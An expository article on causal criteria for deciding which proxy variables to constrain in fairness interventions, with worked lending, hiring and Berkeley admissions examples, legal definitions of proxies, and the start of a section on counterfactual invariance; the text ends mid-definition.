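# Causal criteria for deciding which proxy variables to constrain in fairness interventions

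## Causal graphs, fairness measures and why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictions about people, such as credit scores or estimates of the risk of reoffending, are acceptable across social groups. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, usually race or sex, on which these predictions should not improperly depend. A proxy is another variable that carries information about the sensitive attribute and through which predictions can depend on it. Writers disagree about the exact definition, but standard examples are postcodes, first names and browsing histories. A fairness intervention changes the training data, the training procedure or the finished predictions to limit dependence on the sensitive attribute. Causal criteria are rules for choosing which variables an intervention should target, based on which variables influence which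 others and how cases got into the dataset.

By the time developers choose which proxy variables to constrain, they have usually already removed race or sex from the inputs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring models from using protected attributes as inputs, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125. Many of the remaining columns correlate with the one that was removed. The developer can delete more of them, leave them alone, or require the predictions to meet some statistical condition. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes the usual routine in regulated fields such as lending, in which reviewers flag some columns as proxies, the developer removes them, and accuracy falls.

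### What survives the deletion

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and a lender approved 60% of past applicants from group 1 and 30% from group 0. The town has two postcodes, East and West, with 90% of group 1 living in East and 90% of group 0 in West. Postcode had no effect of its own on approvals, so within each group, applicants from East and West were approved at the same rate.

A predictor of approval trained with postcode as its only input gives each applicant their postcode's approval rate as a score. Nine-tenths of East belongs to group 1, so East's rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%. West's is 33%. The average score is then 0.9 × 57% + 0.1 × 33% = 54.6% for group 1 and 35.4% for group 0, which leaves 19.2 points of the original 30-point gap.

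If postcode matches group for a fraction q of people, the gap shrinks by a factor of (2q − 1)², which is 0.64 at q = 0.9 and 0.96 at q = 0.99. Decisions can look worse than scores. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%. All of East gets a loan and nobody in West does, which means 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. That is a gap of 80 points, far wider than the one in the historical record. (With group itself as the input, the same cut-off would have produced a gap of 100, so the deletion did help a little.)

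Real datasets rarely have one column as revealing as this postcode, but many columns together can still reveal the sensitive attribute. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that a visit to a single website may be only slightly more common among women, while a whole browsing history can identify a person's sex quite accurately. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls this "redundant encodings", a term it takes from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst.

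To measure how redundant the encodings are, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier in seven datasets to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining inputs. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the postcode above would give 0.90. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a widely used set of US income records, 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on local crime rates, and 0.998 for gender from chest X-rays. It was only 0.69 for race in the Compas reoffending records, so the severity of the problem varies between datasets.

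Ceccon and colleagues also trained models without the sensitive attribute on biased labels, which they created by changing favourable labels for the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. When they flipped every such label in Adult, the gap between men and women in the share of truly favourable cases that the model classified correctly rose from 0.08 to 0.55. In Compas, the gap barely changed. A model can reproduce a bias against a group only as far as its inputs identify the group. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the effect of the flipped labels also weakened within a single dataset when they removed, one by one, the columns that revealed the most about group membership.

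Deleting the sensitive attribute can even widen the gap between groups. In a lending simulation from Stanford MSE 125, the gap in average scores rose from 10.5 points with the attribute to 14.7 without it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of deletion, because the first model also used applicants' actual repayment ability, while the second used only the proxy. There is a cleaner example, but explaining it requires a causal graph.

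### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. Write A for the sensitive attribute, P for the proxy, Y for the label, X for the model's input and f(X) for its prediction. In the postcode example, segregated housing creates the arrow A → P, the lender's past conduct creates A → Y, and the trained predictor creates P → f(X). Deleting the attribute from the inputs rules out a direct arrow A → f(X), but the path A → P → f(X) remains.

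Whether two variables are associated in the data depends on the paths between them, which can include arrows pointing in either direction, and on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share a value of it.

The path A → P → f(X) is a chain, which carries association unless we condition on the middle variable. Among East residents, for example, everyone scores 57%, whatever their group. In the path P ← A → Y, A is a common cause of P and Y. This path also carries association, so postcode predicts approval without influencing it, which is usually called confounding. Conditioning on A blocks this association. Within group 1, for example, the approval rate is 60% in both postcodes.

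A common effect, or collider, such as X in A → X ← U, instead blocks association along the path unless we condition on X or on anything X influences. This matters in an example from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), where a car insurer wants to predict accident rates Y. Aggressiveness U causes accidents and makes people prefer red cars, X. Members of one racial group like red cars more, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. With race as A, the graph is A → X ← U → Y, so race and accidents are unrelated.

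Suppose the taste for red cars, X, equals A + U, where A is race, coded 0 for half the drivers and 1 for the rest, U has variance 1, and the accident rate, Y, equals U. A regression of Y on X alone has a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so drivers with A = 1 get predictions that are 0.8 higher on average than other drivers with the same true accident rate, and are charged more as a result. A regression on both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U, so including race removes the gap.

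Data collection can unintentionally condition on a collider. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes a medical dataset that includes only people who had lab work. Illness makes lab work more likely, and socioeconomic status may also affect it. If richer people get tested more readily, poorer people in the dataset are more likely to be ill than richer ones, so status and illness are correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the population. Causal graphs represent this selection with a node S whose value is fixed in the data.

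Under the general rule, d-separation, two variables are independent given a set of conditioning variables if every path between them is closed. A path is closed if it contains a conditioned variable that is mid-chain or a common cause. It is also closed if it contains a collider, provided neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the conditioning set. Inferring the graph's structure from an independence in the data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that no two influences cancel exactly.

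A confounder can cancel out a variable's effect on a decision in the overall rates. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example in which a system decides which teachers to fire. A school's neighbourhood influences both how strong a teacher's class is at the start of the year and whether she is fired, and the strength of the class also influences the firing. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. In rich neighbourhoods, however, it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and under 7% of the others. The overall rates don't show this difference because only a fifth of classes in rich neighbourhoods start out weak.

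The 5.8% figures are observational because they describe teachers who happened to get each kind of class. An intervention sets class strength for every teacher, regardless of neighbourhood, which means deleting the arrows into that variable in the graph. Weighting each neighbourhood by its share of the population gives a firing rate of 13% if all teachers had weak classes and 4.4% if all had strong ones. With A as class strength, the observational probability is written P(Y | A = a) and the interventional one P(Y | do(A = a)).

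Interventions describe populations, so claims about individuals use potential outcomes, where X(a) is the input a person would have had if A had been a. Each person has an X(0) and an X(1), but the data contain only one of them. For example, the file of a woman who was turned down for a job does not include what would have happened if she had been a man. Counterfactual invariance requires f(X(0)) and f(X(1)) to agree for each person, so a developer cannot check it directly in a dataset, but can check independences.

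### Three group fairness measures

Anthis and Veitch write the three most common fairness measures as independence statements. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same value of". The right-hand columns apply each measure to the predictor that uses only postcode.

| Measure | Statement | Quantity to compare | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
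| Demographic parity | f(X) ⊥ A | average score | 54.6% | 35.4% |
| Equalized odds | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y | average score among past approvals | 54.6% | 35.4% |
| Calibration across groups | Y ⊥ A \| f(X) | approval rate among people who score 57% | 60% | 30% |

The predictor fails all three. It fails the criterion in the last row because 57%, although the correct rate for East as a whole, is too low for one group and too high for the other. A predictor with the attribute as an input would score people at 60% and 30% and satisfy calibration. *Classification* notes that ordinary training tends to produce calibration across groups when the inputs identify the group, but generally does not otherwise.

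When base rates differ, so that Y is more common in one group than in another, no useful predictor can in general satisfy any two of these measures together. Demographic parity and calibration conflict because demographic parity requires the score to be independent of group, and calibration requires the label to be independent of group once the score is known. Together, these conditions imply that the label is independent of group, which contradicts the differing base rates. The exceptions are special cases such as a perfectly accurate predictor.

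The best-known dispute over the measures concerns COMPAS, a risk score that informed bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. By Stanford MSE 125's count, 52.3% of Black and 39.1% of White defendants were rearrested within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the score had labelled 42.3% of Black and 22.0% of White defendants as medium or high risk, which violates equalized odds. Among defendants with that label, 65.0% of Black and 59.5% of White defendants were rearrested, which is much closer to calibration. The news organisation ProPublica relied on the first comparison and the score's maker, Northpointe, on the second, and both calculated correctly. All three measures depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and f(X), so none can distinguish a gap that the decision-maker created from one that already existed.

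### What "controlling for" a variable can mean

"Controlling for" can mean several different operations, and a small change to the postcode example shows how they differ. Suppose an East address now adds 10 percentage points to the chance of approval in either group. Group 1 then has approval rates of 65% in East and 55% in West, and group 0 has rates of 35% and 25%.

An analyst who controls for postcode conditions on it, which means she compares the groups within each postcode. This does not change the predictor. She finds a 30-point gap between the groups in both East and West. How to interpret that gap depends on the causal graph. Conditioning on a common cause removes confounding, conditioning on a mediator removes the part of the attribute's influence that passes through it, and conditioning on a collider adds a new association.

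A developer who controls for group may instead constrain the predictor so that its predictions are independent of A. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, do this with a training penalty that grows with the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions. They compute the distance either over all cases, which aims at f(X) ⊥ A, or separately for each value of the label, which aims at f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Developers can also transform the inputs beforehand or adjust the scores afterwards. With postcode as the only input, the only way to satisfy demographic parity is to give everyone 45%, which also removes the 10 points that an East address really does add.

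The penalty requires a record of A. Lenders often have none and estimate A from surnames and addresses. This is risky because independence from an estimated attribute does not imply independence from the true one, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of applicant, whose chances of belonging to group 1 are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. If the lender assigns each applicant to the more likely group, the 90% and 60% kinds go in group 1 and the rest in the other group. If it then approves the 90% and 40% kinds, half of each estimated group gets a loan, but the true approval rates are 65% for group 1 and 35% for the other group.

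Finally, a developer can make postcode independent of group in the training data, for instance by reweighting the records until East and West each contain both groups in equal parts. East's approval rate is then 50% and West's 40%, so a predictor trained on the reweighted records learns the effect of address but nothing about group. Among real applicants, however, the two groups are still unevenly split between East and West, so when the lender scores them, group 1 averages 49% and group 0 averages 41%. This gap of 8 points compares with 27.2 for a predictor trained on the raw records and none for the constrained one.

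Sharma alters the column instead of the weights. A separate model uses the other columns to correct each person's value so that no range of values singles out a group. In 2018 census data for California, people of "some other race" made up 11.7% of the records but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education from an income classifier lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One altered version of the column reduced the highest concentration to 16% and kept roughly three-quarters of the AUC lost by deletion. But Sharma's test examines one column at a time, and the correction relies on other columns that together reveal group membership, which the classifier still has and can combine.

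## Proxies and legitimate explanations in a causal graph

Reviewers usually flag a column as a proxy because it correlates with race or sex, but under other definitions of "proxy" they would flag different columns. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared these definitions and found no single set of conditions that covers every use. Some writers call a variable a proxy if it correlates with the sensitive attribute, some only if the attribute influences it, some only if the model uses it, and some only if it is useful because of its link to the attribute.

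Two entries on a CV show how much the choice matters. One is a career gap, which we can suppose is more common among women because they more often leave work to look after children. The other is childhood membership of a church sports club, with religion as the sensitive attribute.

### Definitions of a proxy

Correlation is the broadest definition, and both entries meet it. So do many other variables, and which ones qualify depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with race across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It is unclear whether this variable is a proxy in a hiring tool sold everywhere but used mostly in Atlanta. The strength of a correlation also depends on which other inputs are known. The language a family speaks at home is much more closely associated with being an immigrant once we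 know which country they live in.

Requiring a strong correlation does not help much. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Datta and colleagues, whose definition Tschantz discusses, also require the attribute to predict the variable. By that definition, in a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room someone uses is a proxy for sex but their locker is not. The locker reveals the room, but nobody could guess the locker from the person's sex.

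*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy causally, as a descendant of A that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A descendant of A is a variable that A influences directly or through other variables. The career gap fits this definition, but the church club does not, because the applicant's religion did not influence it. The parents' religion influenced both, so the graph is A ← parents' religion → club.

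*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) raises this objection with the example of a regulator who must certify a bank's lending software. The religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent proxy for the applicant's religion, even though it is a cause of it. In a harder case, the software works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences the holidays in the world, but in the software's causal graph the holidays are an input with no arrow leading to them. If the regulator changes the applicant's religion in the software, the social media posts stay the same and so does the decision.

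For the first problem, Chockler and Halpern have the regulator treat every ancestor of a sensitive variable as sensitive too, so the church club then descends from a sensitive variable. For the second, they return to correlation to find the proxies that the causal graph leaves out. The regulator checks whether any combination of unapproved inputs shifts the probability of a sensitive characteristic by more than a set fraction of its standard deviation, first alone and then given the approved inputs. The second check is necessary because some inputs are revealing only in combination. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own pets, but pet ownership goes with high salaries among men and has no relation to salary among women. Owning a pet then reveals nothing about sex by itself, but it does when combined with a high salary.

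A variable can reveal the attribute without affecting any decision, so a third group of definitions requires the model to use it. The simplest test is to change the variable, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the prediction changes. A model could pass this test by giving no weight to career gaps and a large weight to years of experience, but people with gaps would still score lower because gaps reduce experience. A test of the total effect changes the gap and lets experience change with it. This catches the indirect penalty, but as Tschantz shows, it can miss a use that the simpler test detects. For example, if a model adds a variable P to another input that always equals −P, the two cancel and the total effect is zero.

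The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2020), in a definition Tschantz quotes, say that a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its unequal effect on a protected group. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with causal graphs in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. Women tend to drive more safely than men and so make fewer insurance claims. An insurer without a direct measure of care might find that part-time workers make fewer claims because more of them are women. Part-time work then predicts claims through the path part-time work ← sex → careful driving → claims, and using it counts as proxy discrimination.

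Their contrasting example is a hiring model that uses an applicant's vocabulary to predict qualifications. If education widens vocabulary and also makes people less religious, the model disadvantages religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, and would do so even if religion did not exist. Prince and Schwarcz would class this as ordinary indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule happens to affect groups unequally.

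Tschantz turns the definition into a check on data. Conditioning on A should remove the association between P and Y, while conditioning on P should leave an association between A and Y. (Veitch and colleagues call a similar condition on a whole input a purely spurious association.) In the lending example, the postcode passes this check when address has no effect of its own on approvals. It fails when an East address adds 10 points to the chance of approval, because the postcode then still predicts approval within each group. But part of its usefulness still comes from group membership, so it remains a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" criterion.

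Whether the career gap is a proxy in this sense depends on why it predicts poor appraisals in a given workplace. If it does so only because managers mark women down, the association disappears when we compare women with women and men with men. If time away makes skills rusty, the association persists within each sex, and the gap is not a proxy in this sense, even though the model gives women lower scores on average. The church club fails the test of causal descent, but it would still count as a proxy here if it predicted past promotions only because managers favoured people of their own religion.

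An auditor can look for the same thing by retraining the model with the attribute included and checking whether the weight on P falls. Tschantz warns that the result depends on the algorithm. If two identical inputs each predict the label perfectly, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either input a weight of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when both are included. The auditor would conclude that each is a proxy for the other.

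### Approved variables and suspect ones

A variable can be a proxy under several of these definitions and still be a reasonable basis for a decision. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore introduce a second label, "resolving variable", for a variable that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Chockler and Halpern's "allowed" variables, such as salary in a loan application, are the same thing.

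The two labels give two criteria, both about directed paths, whose arrows all point forwards:

- A variable exhibits **unresolved discrimination** if it is not itself resolving and there is a directed path to it from A that passes through no resolving variable.
- A variable exhibits **potential proxy discrimination** if it is not itself a proxy and there is a directed path to it from A that passes through a proxy.

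The prediction f(X) is the variable of most interest. Kilbertus and colleagues associate the first criterion with a sceptic, who forbids every path from the attribute to the prediction unless it passes through an approved variable, and the second with a benevolent observer, who allows every path unless it passes through a suspect variable. They therefore call the criteria dual. If every path contained exactly one labelled variable, the two observers would forbid the same paths.

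The sceptic and the benevolent observer disagree about paths that nobody has labelled. If sex influences hobbies, hobbies influence the wording of a CV, and the wording influences the score, the sceptic forbids this unlabelled path and the benevolent observer allows it. The benevolent criterion even permits the arrow A → f(X), since no proxy lies between the two. The observers also disagree about a path with both labels on it, such as sex → career gap → years of experience → score, if the gap is a proxy and experience is resolving. The sceptic accepts this path because it passes through experience, while the benevolent observer rejects it because it passes through the gap.

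Neither criterion flags the church club, because both cover only directed paths from the applicant's religion, and none of these reaches the club. For the same reason, the criteria differ from the group fairness measures they resemble. With no resolving variables, the sceptic's criterion is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, but predictions that satisfy it can still correlate with the attribute through a common cause. The criterion is a causal counterpart of equalized odds when the true label Y is the only resolving variable.

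Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute A, inputs, label and prediction can in general determine whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, so a causal graph is necessary. Their proof compares two causal models that produce the same joint distribution. In the first, A influences an input X₁, which alone determines the chance of a favourable label, so the best predictor is X₁. In the second, A influences the label, the label influences another input X₂, and the best predictor is X₂ + A. The equations are chosen so that X₁ equals X₂ + A in both models. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the first predictor depends on A only through X₁, while the second uses A directly and therefore exhibits unresolved discrimination.

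The two worlds can match only if some influences cancel exactly, which the faithfulness assumption rules out. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellation is normal in designed predictors, because designers often try to cancel an influence.

### Removing a proxy's influence from a linear model

The word "potential" in the second criterion allows for this cancellation. A path through a proxy may exist while its overall effect is zero. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore define proxy discrimination itself by an intervention. A predictor exhibits none if, for every pair of values p and p′,

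P(f | do(P = p)) = P(f | do(P = p′)).

Setting the proxy P to a different value for everyone must leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. The intervention is on P instead of the protected attribute A partly because an employer can change the name on a CV, whereas it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean.

Deleting the proxy removes its influence on the model only if it doesn't influence any of the other inputs. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a model that screens CVs for a software job. The model gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. But people who study computing gain programming experience by doing so, so their degree subject still affects the score.

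A numerical version shows how the removal works. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, in equal numbers, let P be the number of programming courses taken and X the years of programming experience, with P and X measured relative to the average woman. Suppose that

P = A + N_P,  X = A + βP + N_X,  f = λ_P P + λ_X X,

where N_P and N_X are independent noise and β = 0.5. Men take one more course on average, each course adds half a year of experience, and men have a further year for reasons unrelated to courses. The procedure has four steps.

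1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p. The arrow from sex to courses disappears.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the predictor, which gives f = (λ_P + βλ_X)p + λ_X(A + N_X).
3. Require that f not depend on p, so λ_P = −βλ_X.
4. Fit the remaining weight to the labelled data. The predictor is f = λ_X(X − βP), which here is λ_X(X − 0.5P).

The model uses the number of courses only to subtract their contribution to experience. Since X − 0.5P equals A + N_X, a one-year gap between men and women remains, and the benevolent observer allows it.

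A common shortcut is to regress X on P and keep the residual. If N_P has variance 0.25, the slope is 1 instead of the correct 0.5, because sex raises both courses and experience, which inflates their association. Subtracting one year per course therefore overcorrects, and each extra course then lowers the score. A regression on both courses and sex would recover the 0.5, provided sex is the only common cause. Kilbertus and colleagues stress that this kind of direct effect is generally hard to estimate.

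Now suppose the employer regards courses as a legitimate reason for differences in experience, which makes P a resolving variable. The predictor should then remove the direct influence of sex on experience and keep the influence that passes through courses. The predictor X − A, which equals 0.5P + N_X, does this. The table sets λ_X to 1.

| Predictor | What it does | Effect of one more course | Average gap, men minus women |
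|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ignores the issue | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| X − 0.5P | Removes the influence of courses | 0 | 1.0 |
| X − P | Overcorrects through the regression shortcut | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| X − A | Keeps only the influence through courses | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The original gap of 1.5 years consists of 1.0 year through the direct path and 0.5 years through courses. One of the two correct procedures removes the direct part and keeps the part through courses, and the other does the reverse.

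Removing the proxy's influence requires the proxy as an input, while removing unresolved discrimination requires the sensitive attribute A, which anti-discrimination law may bar. Without A, the only way to meet the condition in this example is to set the weight on experience to zero and predict from courses alone. That also discards the experience people gained through courses, which the employer wanted to keep.

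### Admissions at Berkeley

The standard example of a resolving variable is department choice at the University of California, Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graduate division had 12,763 applicants to 101 departments in autumn 1973. It admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. At the men's rate, it would have admitted roughly 415 more women.

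In 1975, Peter Bickel and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes in admission rates within departments. Women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Two imaginary departments can reproduce the totals. If one admits 50% of applicants of either sex and the other 30%, and 71% of men but only 23% of women apply to the first, the overall rates are 44.2% for men and 34.6% for women. This pattern, a gap in the total that disappears within the parts, is an example of Simpson's paradox.

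In the usual graph, sex (A) affects the admission decision (Y) through department (D), along the path A → D → Y, and possibly also directly, through an arrow A → Y. Treating D as resolving means accepting the path through department, so only the direct arrow would be discriminatory. Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments, found too little evidence of a difference, and concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

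This conclusion rests partly on the moral judgement that the university should not be held responsible for women's choice of departments or for the number of places in each. Someone who thought that advisers had steered women away from certain subjects, or that the university had underfunded the departments women preferred, could accept all the figures and still reject the conclusion.

It also rests on the factual assumption that nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this at the time, suggesting that the applicant's state of residence might influence both. Bhadane and colleagues add technical skill as another possible factor. If skill does influence both, department is a collider on the path A → D ← skill → Y, and comparing men and women within a department creates a new association between sex and skill.

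Suppose half the men who apply to a department are well prepared, but three-quarters of the women are, because less prepared women tend to apply elsewhere. The department admits 80% of well-prepared men, 60% of well-prepared women and 20% of everyone else. Its overall admission rate is 50% for both sexes, so the usual analysis would find nothing wrong.

Bhadane and colleagues looked for a test that still works when such a confounder may exist. Their idea is to treat sex as an instrumental variable, one that affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable, here the department. Suppose sex has no direct effect on decisions and shares no hidden cause with the other variables. Each applicant then either would or would not get into a given department d, regardless of their sex. Men who applied and got in belong to the first category, and women who applied and failed belong to the second.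 No one can belong to both, so

P(D = d, admitted | man) + P(D = d, rejected | woman) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. A violation in any department would be evidence of a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues show that, with this confounding allowed, a definition of fairness based on the missing arrow, one based on interventions and one based on individual counterfactuals all lead to the same test.

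They applied it to the six largest departments. They sampled a million distributions in proportion to their plausibility given the data, and none violated the inequalities. The data are compatible with a model that has no direct arrow, but also with models that have one, so the result does not show that the university was fair. Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable" from these records.

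The test could hardly have detected moderate discrimination. The sum in the inequality cannot exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. Across all departments these shares total 200%, so at most one department can exceed 100%, and every other department passes regardless of how it treats women. The test would detect the imaginary department that holds women to a higher standard only if that department attracted a very large share of all applicants and treated the sexes very differently. The 2025 work therefore weakens Bickel's conclusion without supporting the opposite one. Settling the question would require records of applicants' preparation or some other way to rule out the confounder.

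### Judging whole paths

Labels on variables are sometimes too coarse. An employer might accept that a career gap lowers a score by leaving an applicant with less experience, but object to a further penalty for the gap itself. Both paths run from sex through the gap, so labelling the gap as either a proxy or resolving treats them alike. Path-specific fairness labels the paths instead. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) constrain a model so that the attribute has little or no effect along the paths judged unfair. Silvia Chiappa (2019) requires each individual's decision to be the same as it would have been if the attribute had been different along the unfair paths only.

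At Berkeley, the usual version of this idea blocks A → Y and keeps A → D → Y. The corresponding quantity is the natural direct effect. Imagine that every woman applies to the department she would have chosen anyway, but the form says she is a man. The effect is the resulting change in the women's admission rate. If there is no hidden confounder, it equals

Σ_d [P(Y = 1 | D = d, man) − P(Y = 1 | D = d, woman)] × P(D = d | woman).

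The effect is the average gap between men's and women's admission rates across departments, weighted by the share of women who apply to each. In the two-department example it is zero, because each department admits men and women at the same rate. If the easier department admitted only 40% of women, a gap of 10 points, the effect would be 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 points.

The average effect can be close to zero even when both departments discriminate, because opposite biases can cancel out. If the harder department then favoured women by 3 points, the effect would be 2.3 − 0.77 × 3, or almost exactly zero. Bhadane and colleagues make this point in general terms, and prefer definitions that require each department to be fair. Path-specific methods also need more knowledge than the simpler criteria. If an unmeasured variable influences both department and decision, the natural direct effect can only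 be estimated as a range. Kilbertus and colleagues label variables partly because they thought judging every path separately would be too tedious in practice.

Whichever approach a developer takes, the graph shows only the routes by which an attribute affects a decision. Labelling a route suspect or legitimate takes a moral or legal judgement. In the programming example, the same equations led to either X − 0.5P or X − A, depending on whether someone regarded courses as suspect or legitimate. Chockler and Halpern assign this judgement to a regulator. The bank asks to use a variable and must show a business need for it, and the regulator decides whether to allow it.

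Deciding which variables to allow can be hard. Chockler and Halpern borrow a case in which a state government hires budget analysts and prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past. This preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Even if a graph with arrows from race to university and from university to job performance were correct, the regulator would still have to decide whether university rank is an acceptable criterion. Chockler and Halpern note that groups who still find the system discriminatory might legally challenge the regulator's choice of allowed variables.

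### Proxies in law

California's employment regulations define a proxy in statistical terms. According to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), the state approved its rules on automated employment decisions on 27 June 2025, to take effect on 1 October. The Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", where the Act is the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The definition sets no threshold for "closely" and does not mention cause.

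An earlier draft required only that the characteristic be "technically neutral" and "correlated" with a protected one. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) cited a 1990 court case and a White House document that describes proxies as "highly correlated" with demographic features to support that wording.

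In TechEquity's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Algorithmic Decisionmaking Tools* (2024), worker and civil rights groups objected to the later version. They thought that "correlated" might lead courts to demand mathematical proof and that "closely" was vague. They pointed out that the definition covers a single characteristic, such as a postcode, but not a combination of characteristics that together reveal a protected one. They proposed adding combinations and replacing "closely correlated" with "associated", but the final text adopted neither change.

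Being a proxy does not make a variable unlawful in California. The state's employment rules prohibit automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate on a protected basis, subject to the available defences. Mayer Brown's law firm summary, *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025), explains that an employer may use a neutral tool with unequal effects if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who screens out applicants with career gaps might therefore be using a proxy legally. The rules define a proxy by its correlation with a protected basis, and the defence determines whether its use is acceptable, much as the "resolving" label does in a causal graph.

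The job-relatedness defence can require a model's scores either to correlate with job performance or to explain it. Tschantz cites legal scholars who worry that machine-learning models satisfy the defence too easily under US federal employment law. A model selects variables because they correlate with some measure of job performance, so testing it for that correlation is nearly circular. Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann would require an employer whose model has an unequal effect to show that its scores explain job performance.

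European law gives more weight to the connection between a proxy and the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues explain that using a criterion "inextricably" linked to a protected characteristic can amount to direct discrimination, which the law generally does not allow to be justified. A looser statistical link leads only to indirect discrimination, which an employer may justify. Under EU law, pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex, and marriage is inextricably linked to sexual orientation in countries that do not let same-sex couples marry, but country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

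British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In the leading case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, so it was direct sex discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat less strict, and has found that a ban on large political, philosophical or religious signs at work may directly discriminate on religious grounds, even though some people might wear such a sign for political reasons.

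Judges often test the link by asking whether the person would have fared better "but for" the characteristic, which is a causal question. But they don't treat every such cause as a reason for the treatment. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he wouldn't have dismissed her if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship and that her sex was only part of the background.

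Weerts and colleagues propose asking separately whether a proxy is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic and whether it significantly influenced the outcome. They illustrate the first question with the Adult income records. The categories "husband" and "wife" match sex almost perfectly, and a person in one category would have been in the other if their sex had been different. Everyone born in Laos is listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but only 23 people are in this group, and it is far from obvious that they would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different.

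They also think European courts might accept combinations of variables as proxies, though it is unclear how complex a combination could be. Their example is a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Everyone above a certain age who attended the school is a man, although neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex.

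## Counterfactual invariance and the parts of an input

The labels "proxy" and "resolving" apply to named variables, such as postcode or department. A product review or the free text of a CV isn't divided into such variables, and information about A can be spread over its topic, tone and wording. Developers of language software therefore often test for unwanted dependence by changing a word that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction changes.

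*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports stress tests of this kind on commercial programs that rate text as positive, neutral or negative. Google's program failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, and 15.1% of those that swapped people's names. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

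### The definition

Veitch and colleagues wanted to state exactly what a model must do to pass such tests. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′ of A,

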